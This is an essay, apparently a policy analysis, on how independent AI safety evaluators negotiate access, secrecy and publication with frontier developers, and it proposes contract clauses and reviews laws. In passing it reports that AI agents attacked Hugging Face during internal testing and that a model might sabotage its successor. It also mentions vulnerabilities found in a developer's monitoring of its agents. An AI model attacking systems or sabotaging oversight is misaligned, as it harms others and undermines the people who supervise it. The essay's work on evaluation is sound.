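Only a few companies build frontier models, and each is the sole supplier of its own. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier safety evaluation. This scarcity gives evaluators less bargaining power than it usually would, because most of this testing is voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can choose another evaluator, rely on its own staff or skip the test.

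The developer also decides who sees its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put their future access at risk. The developer can leave an evaluator out next time without making any threat, and the evaluator may never learn whether an unwelcome report was the cause.

Refusing money, as METR does, removes only part of this dependence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it pays evaluators or merely invites them. Payment can create a conflict of interest, but unpaid evaluators may still face limits on what they can report. Evaluators often share professional and social networks with developers' employees, so turning down a contract may mean turning down friends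 or former colleagues.

Evaluators also have little time to negotiate. Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared outside testing at eight developers, reports that no outside evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release. The longest period was three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for Grok 4. An evaluator with three weeks would lose a third of its testing time if it spent one week arguing over a clause. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that short deadlines, together with limited access and information, already make evaluations less rigorous. An evaluator could try to settle the terms months ahead, but the developer has little reason to hurry before it needs the test.

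Once a model is on sale, its developer can no longer fix a problem before the public encounters it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even testing the finished model just before launch is too late for some risks. While only the developer's staff are using a model, it might sabotage its successor. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work itself. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing. If Apollo is right, the most valuable access is the kind that only a developer can grant, and an evaluator gives up more by refusing the developer's terms.

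### Testing without a contract

An evaluator can still do useful work without a contract. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without OpenAI's approval if they independently test the released model. Evaluators have even more freedom with open-weight models, because nobody can take back a copy they have already downloaded.

For some tests, having no contract is an advantage. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company would notice a criminal splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the tester needs to look like an ordinary customer, because special treatment would spoil the result. But the tester may have to break the company's terms of use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, so a tester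 can face these risks even without signing an NDA.

Tests of public models can also go wrong in ways that outsiders struggle to detect. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. The tester may then publish a score that mixes results from two models.

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test versions without safeguards or models used only internally, and to see how the company supervises its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week exercise inside the company. Nobody could have found these by testing the public version of Claude, because customers never use the monitoring software.

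Even a contract may not provide enough access. In the summer of 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

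### An illustrative example with two evaluators

Suppose a developer will choose one of two equally suitable evaluators, A and B, and wants the work kept secret. The numbers are invented. Access is worth 10 to either evaluator and secrecy reduces that value by 4, so a secret contract is worth 6.

If both accept secrecy, the developer picks one at random and each can expect half of 6, which is 3. If both refuse and the developer gives in, each can expect half of 10, which is 5. If only one accepts, it gets the contract and the other gets nothing.

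| | B accepts secrecy | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts secrecy | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 0 |
| A refuses | A gets 0, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B accepts, A gets 3 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 6 by accepting and 5 by refusing. Whatever B does, A does better by accepting, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both accept and expect 3, although each would have got 5 if both had refused.

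A and B could promise each other to refuse, but each would gain 1 by breaking the promise. The promise is more likely to hold if they expect to compete for many contracts. If A breaks it and B then starts accepting secrecy too, A gains 1 now but loses 2 on every later contract. This deters A only if B would find out what A did. If A's contract forbids it to reveal the terms, B may never learn why it lost the work. Secret terms therefore make it harder for evaluators to keep refusing together, whether or not the developer intends this.

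This assumes that the developer would give in. If it would rather work with nobody, a joint refusal leaves both evaluators with 0, and the model goes without an outside test. Signing is then better for each evaluator and for the two together. The evaluators may not know what the developer will do. If the chance that it gives in is *p*, each can expect 5*p* from a joint refusal, which is better than 3 only if *p* is above 60%, so two evaluators who thought the odds were even would do better to sign.

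The outcome also depends on how much secrecy harms an evaluator. Suppose donors and readers trusted secret work less, so that secrecy reduced a contract's value to an evaluator by 6, leaving only 4. If the developer would give in to a joint refusal, neither evaluator would gain by breaking it, because 4 is less than the 5 it would get by holding out. Each would still have to trust the other to refuse, since an evaluator that refuses alone gets nothing.

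Real evaluators are harder to replace than A and B. The nine outside testers OpenAI named for GPT-5 had different specialities, such as biological risks for SecureBio and deception for Apollo. A tester with a rare skill can ask for better terms, but a developer with nine testers loses relatively little if one withdraws.

A joint refusal could also backfire in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless they can't find any after reasonable efforts. If all the qualified evaluators refused the same clause, a developer might claim this exception and release its model without an outside test.

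### What organisations say they refuse

Apollo published its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate, at least until the field finds a better way to fund evaluations. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot help evaluate it. Apollo also rejects work that would misrepresent its research or results, and says it wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations.

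The norms contain no rule on naming clients or disclosing contract terms. The ban on misrepresentation might help if a developer quoted only the reassuring half of a report, but it is unlikely to help if nothing is published. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy by default, and staff must justify lowering it, because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. That risk is a reason to protect research details, but it has little to do with hiding a client's name.

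Safety organisations find it easier to take a public stand on money than on secrecy. A developer loses nothing when an evaluator works for free or insists on a fee that doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that refuses secrecy may lose the work. METR and Apollo disagree about whether to take a developer's money, but both try to stop a developer from buying a favourable result. Epoch AI came to regret its FrontierMath contract and now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access.

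By September 2026 Apollo had moved towards more openness, at least for evaluators who work inside a developer. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold up.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators also took a joint position on conflicts of interest, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid stricter evaluators. But an open letter binds only its signatories, so a developer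 can still hire an evaluator that didn't sign.

### Refusals and renegotiations on record

No prominent safety organisation appears to have announced that it turned down a developer's NDA, or that it lost access because it refused one. None appears to be saying at present that an NDA stops it from naming a particular developer. Epoch did say that an NDA had stopped it from naming OpenAI, but only after it had permission to name the company.

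A lack of public refusals doesn't show that refusals are rare. An evaluator that turned down a contract may keep quiet because it hopes for a better one next year and doesn't want to embarrass the developer. An evaluator that signed may be unable to discuss what it tried to change. An evaluator's own rules can also limit what it discloses. METR (2026), for example, warns its staff against confirming a lack of access.

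Some testers go unnamed. Google DeepMind said publicly that civil society groups and commercial firms had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not identify them. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but did not name the testers either. Brundage and colleagues note that when a company doesn't name its assessors, outsiders usually can't tell whether the assessors are allowed to discuss the work. An NDA may forbid it, or the testers may prefer to stay anonymous.

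The best documented renegotiation took place in October 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

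Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

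Nobody has explained publicly why Anthropic's talks changed. Amodei's promise probably helped the evaluators, because they could point out that strict editorial control would break it. Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners also fits the bargaining analysis, because an evaluator with a strong record is harder to replace. Anthropic has a fair reason to be more careful with a firm that has not yet shown it can keep secrets, but that supports only a right to remove secrets, not to approve the whole report.

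The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for trade secrets to reach a rival, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer, and so less able to resist its demands when the contract came up for renewal.

CAISI's renegotiation of its earlier agreements is not evidence that testers objected to secrecy, because NIST attributed it to new instructions from the administration.

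### Whether to sign

Defenders of confidential access argue that it lets evaluators warn a developer in time and learn things that no outsider could. UK AISI describes outside evaluators both as independent checks on companies' claims and as constructive partners who help make systems safer. Evaluators can help a company make its systems safer even if the public never sees their work.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, is good evidence for this view. Anyone could download and retrain gpt-oss, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It trained the model towards harmful biological and cyber abilities and measured the results. Over several weeks it showed outside assessors its methods and records, and they recommended improvements. OpenAI reports that it changed the final process as a result. It also published which recommendations it had adopted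 and why it rejected the others. The timing mattered because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

Other evaluators have also changed what developers did. CAISI and AISI found weaknesses that companies then fixed, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct part of a risk report. These cases support confidential access but not hiding the relationship, because the public knows who the evaluators were in each case. The improvements were to safeguards, methods and reports, and none of these cases shows a developer cancelling a launch because of what an outside evaluator found. Evaluators may have achieved more in private that the public can't know about.

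Critics object that an evaluator can make a developer look more trustworthy than it is. Kalkar and colleagues warn that outside evaluation can appear independent while developers largely set its terms. FrontierMath is the clearest example of a hidden relationship misleading people, because readers thought the test had no ties to an AI company. The mistaken beliefs about METR in 2024 are weaker evidence, because people knew it had worked with OpenAI and only overestimated its access.

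A developer can also gain unearned credibility from evaluators whose involvement is public. According to Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards include about outside tests, although it lets the evaluators check its summaries for accuracy. Google DeepMind's own experts wrote the reports on outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and rated the severity of the findings. Because Google did not name the testers, readers could not ask them whether the reports were fair.

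There is less evidence that evaluators soften their conclusions to keep a developer happy. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 shows that an evaluator with privileged access can be blunt. However, METR does not take Anthropic's money, and a commercial firm might find it harder to be blunt. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a softened report, because they never see the harsher draft.

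On this evidence, an evaluator is usually right to sign an NDA that protects the developer's information, as long as the evaluator may later say that it did the work and describe the NDA's main terms. The evaluator can still warn the developer about problems it finds, and the public can judge how much the test is worth. Keeping the relationship secret after launch does little to make the warning more useful, and it makes people more likely to trust a result for the wrong reasons.

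The choice is harder if the developer insists on keeping the relationship secret permanently. An evaluator that expects to find a serious danger might reasonably accept, because a private warning could prevent more harm than a public refusal. But it should at least require the developer not to advertise the test, because a developer should not use a test to reassure people who aren't allowed to know who ran it or on what terms.

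Evaluators are still accepting less than developers have promised. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The four could have refused to sign until OpenAI offered everything Altman had promised, but nobody was forcing OpenAI to offer them anything, and it might have gone ahead without them.

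## Contract terms and laws that would allow disclosure

No standard contract exists for outside assessments, so each evaluator negotiates its own. Two papers from 2026 propose what such a contract should contain. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January, describes an auditing profession that would take years to build. Charnock and colleagues published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. It is closer to a checklist for people about to sign a contract.

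### The auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor had to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Publishing an audit's level would show readers how far they could trust a reassuring conclusion, without disclosing any internal documents.

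The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also calls for standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. In the earlier example of the two evaluators, the developer would then gain nothing from choosing the more compliant one, because both would have to work on the same terms.

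The proposal keeps NDAs but narrows their use. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a restrictive NDA, while the rest of the team saw less. Public reports would have a standard structure covering the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The summary of the paper's principles has no separate rule on naming the parties, but a public audit of a company would almost have to name it.

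### Four areas to settle before an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues want the developer and its embedded evaluators to agree on four areas before the work starts.

The first is access rights. Evaluators should see what the developer's own staff would see for similar work. They should also get anything else relevant that they ask for, unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Otherwise, a developer could restrict access just as an evaluator came close to finding something embarrassing.

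Security and information-handling terms cover company laptops, activity logs, escorts, NDAs and limits on taking copies out of the building. Strict limits on copies can make a developer more comfortable with what evaluators see on site. The contract also has to settle who stores, reviews and deletes the evaluators' notes. The paper warns that giving the developer too much control over notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, and suggests escrow, in which a neutral party holds the material, as one option. Without their notes, evaluators can't easily defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

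To protect their independence, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the findings. The paper doesn't require them to publish the fee, but it suggests that a detailed report could summarise the main terms of the engagement. It rejects a blanket ban on people with past connections to AI companies, because too few experts would remain.

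Legal protection would include a contractual safe harbour limited to good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract should also preserve whistleblowing rights and explain what happens if a court demands documents. Developers worry about such demands, and may hesitate to share board minutes or incident reports if sharing them makes it easier for a court to obtain them.

The paper considers four degrees of public disclosure: none, a statement of the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report. It recommends detailed reports at least every three months. A bare statement can do harm because readers may assume the developer passed the review. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings but not the statement. This is milder than a silent exit, but the paper ultimately calls for a guarantee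 that developers can't block findings at all.

Existing contracts limit disclosure. For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to since September

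On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic editorial freedom and continuing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic would be able to redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

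Anthropic has nearly kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had moved in. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly. The third tier, so far used by METR, adds employee-like access.

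SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it might expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face. First-tier and third-tier reports could both use the term "independent evaluator", but readers can find out which company had the power to stop which report because Anthropic has published the tiers.

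OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's terms are the best documented, partly because Mowshowitz quotes them at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
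| What the developer may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it withholds because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property |
| Publication | No prior approval and no veto | Two reports covering methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
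| If they disagree | METR may question a redaction publicly without revealing the content | Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that under METR's contract, even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets. But Charnock and colleagues suggest that an embedded team's coworkers outside the developer should periodically review its findings, in case the team grows too friendly with the developer, and the restriction may make such reviews harder.

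Apollo's contract gives OpenAI more control over what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, though it can say that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason to want a check, since casual remarks are often wrong, but the rule is harder to defend when OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo may talk to.

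In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists for Apollo come from Apollo's own announcement.

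METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call an independent assessor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

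OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and AI executives signed in September. The accord is one page long and, as Reuters reported, does not specify how to carry out independent reviews. OpenAI can therefore honour the accord without giving evaluators the employee-level access that Altman promised.

### A sample set of terms

The six clauses below turn the two proposals into contract language. They are a starting point for negotiation, and a lawyer would need to define several of the words.

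> 1. Either party may state that the evaluator assessed the developer, and when it did so, once the developer releases the model or six months after the work begins, whichever comes first.

A developer will worry that six months could run out before a delayed launch. Even then, the clause reveals two names and some dates, but not which model the evaluator saw. A competitor would learn very little from this if the two have worked together before. If the developer fears that attackers would target the evaluator, the contract can still keep the technical details of access secret. Testing firms with several clients could add a similar deadline for disclosing incidents. A thirty-day deadline would have made Google's case at Irregular public by late August, about three weeks before it came out.

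> 2. Every report states what the developer paid the evaluator, including credits and free use of models. It lists the versions tested, the length of access, the safeguards in place and any access requests the developer refused.

Developers will probably object that the next evaluator will use a published fee to ask for more. That would cost them money, but a price range would reduce the effect and is precise enough for readers. The range should come with the share of the evaluator's income that the developer supplies, because readers need to know whether it is 1% or 40%. Developers may dislike publishing the list of refusals even more, because an ordinary security decision can look like a cover-up. They could print their reason beside each refusal, since Charnock and colleagues already expect them to give it to the evaluator.

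> 3. The developer may remove a passage only if it would weaken security, breach legal privilege, expose a third party's confidential information or reveal a trade secret. It may not remove a conclusion. It has fifteen working days to ask for changes, after which the evaluator may publish.

Amodei's list of grounds for redaction is almost the same, but he would also allow redaction of anything "commercially sensitive". Taken literally, that phrase could cover any finding that might lose the company a customer, so the sample clause limits this ground to trade secrets.

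The developer's best argument is that an outsider can't always recognise a trade secret, and nobody can take a secret back once it is published. The developer should therefore provisionally win any dispute about facts. The disputed passage would stay out of the report, but the evaluator could say publicly that it disagrees, as METR may do at Anthropic. A reviewer bound by a separate NDA could settle serious disputes. If a conclusion contains a secret, such as the training method that caused a fault, the evaluator should rewrite it to describe the fault without revealing the method.

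> 4. The published report marks each removal and gives the reason for it. The evaluator states whether the removals affect its conclusions and whether it changed any conclusion at the developer's request.

Showing exactly where text was removed can reveal confidential information. If a blank appears in a paragraph about a model's memory, rivals will guess that the developer has found a new way to build that memory. The evaluator could instead state only which chapter the text was removed from.

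The second sentence of the clause covers influence that does not show up as a redaction. METR and Redwood Research said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were affected by concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This is the clearest evidence so far that evaluators think about future access while they write. A redaction rule cannot cover a sentence that an evaluator decided not to write, so readers depend on evaluators to disclose such influence, as these two did.

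> 5. If either party ends the assessment early, both announce within ten working days that it has ended, when it began and who ended it. Either may give reasons.

Developers will say that the public will assume the worst when a company leaves, and in many cases it will. But a company that left because of a reorganisation can say so, and the evaluator can confirm it, which would clear the company better than silence. If a developer would otherwise refuse to join a first pilot, it and the evaluator could delay the announcement by a few months, but they should not drop it.

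> 6. Nothing in this agreement stops the evaluator or its staff from reporting a serious danger or a suspected breach of the law to a competent authority. The evaluator tells the developer first, unless the delay would increase the danger.

Developers have most reason to fear a clause that lets evaluators warn the government, because officials might leak their secrets or use a report against a company they dislike. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on the threshold for a warning, the body that receives it and what the evaluator must leave out. They also propose that evaluators go first to a named senior employee, then to the board, and to the government only in exceptional cases. They admit that developers may not accept even these terms while assessments are voluntary.

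METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic appears to have had no formal route of this kind. It did not need one, since Anthropic fixed one serious bug within a day of hearing about it. The clause is meant for cases where a developer does not fix a serious problem promptly.

### What listed companies disclose about their auditors

Companies on American stock exchanges already have to follow rules that closely resemble several of these clauses. Each year they must publish what they paid their auditor over the past two years, split into audit, audit-related, tax and other fees. If an auditor resigns or the company dismisses it, the company must report this within four business days to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The company must say which of the two happened and describe certain disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. It must also ask the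 departing auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly.

The letter is worth copying because it lets a company give an innocent explanation for the end of the relationship and lets readers see whether the other side accepts it. This would answer much of the objection to the fifth clause.

Charnock and colleagues note that registered audit firms must describe in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. The firms give this statement to the client's audit committee, a group of board members, and not to the public.

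Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, shows the limits of disclosing fees. It had disclosed that in 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Anyone could see the conflict of interest, and the audit still failed. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Disclosure helps outsiders notice a conflict but doesn't remove it, so evaluators also need the ban on significant commercial ties.

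A listed company that loses its auditor has to find a new one, because the law requires audited accounts. AI developers can often carry on without an evaluator, so the public may hear nothing more after a developer announces that it has lost one.

### What the laws require

A developer that dislikes the six clauses can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them. A law can remove that option, but existing laws deal more with whether developers use outside assessors than with what those assessors may say.

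Illinois has the clearest requirement. Under SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's main section. They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit checks whether a company did what the section requires, which is narrower than checking whether its models are dangerous. The sentence that creates the audit does not require the developer to name the auditor, nor does it give the auditor a right to publish or override a private NDA. On that wording alone, a developer could comply while keeping the auditor's name and findings confidential.

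The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with the exceptions already described. In an earlier paper, Charnock and colleagues pointed out that the code asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Signatories must explain their choice of evaluator in the report they send to the European AI Office, so the regulator should learn who did the testing, though the public need not be told. They must also include any available reports from the evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations, such as an NDA, allow.

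California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It does not require anyone to hire an evaluator, and the developer need not name any it used. The law is more useful on redaction. Developers need a listed ground, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, to redact the safety documents it makes them publish. They must also describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. These rules resemble the third and fourth sample clauses, but they apply to the developer's own documents, not to an evaluator's report.

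Two other Californian bills would regulate the assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, but it would not require developers to commission any. New York's RAISE Act focuses on published safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents, and does not require an outside audit.

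OpenAI's contract excerpts, like most NDAs, allow disclosures that the law requires, so a law might not need to override NDAs to make information public. If a statute required an evaluator to publish its name, fee and conclusions, the evaluator could do so without breaking such a contract. A statute that only permitted publication would not fit this exception, because the evaluator would still be choosing to disclose. To protect that choice, lawmakers would have to void contract terms that forbid disclosure.

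SB 53 forbids developers to make contracts that stop their employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from warning the authorities about certain catastrophic dangers. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic use the company's laptops and see much of what its risk teams see, but they are METR's employees, so their freedom to give the same warning depends mainly on what their contracts allow.
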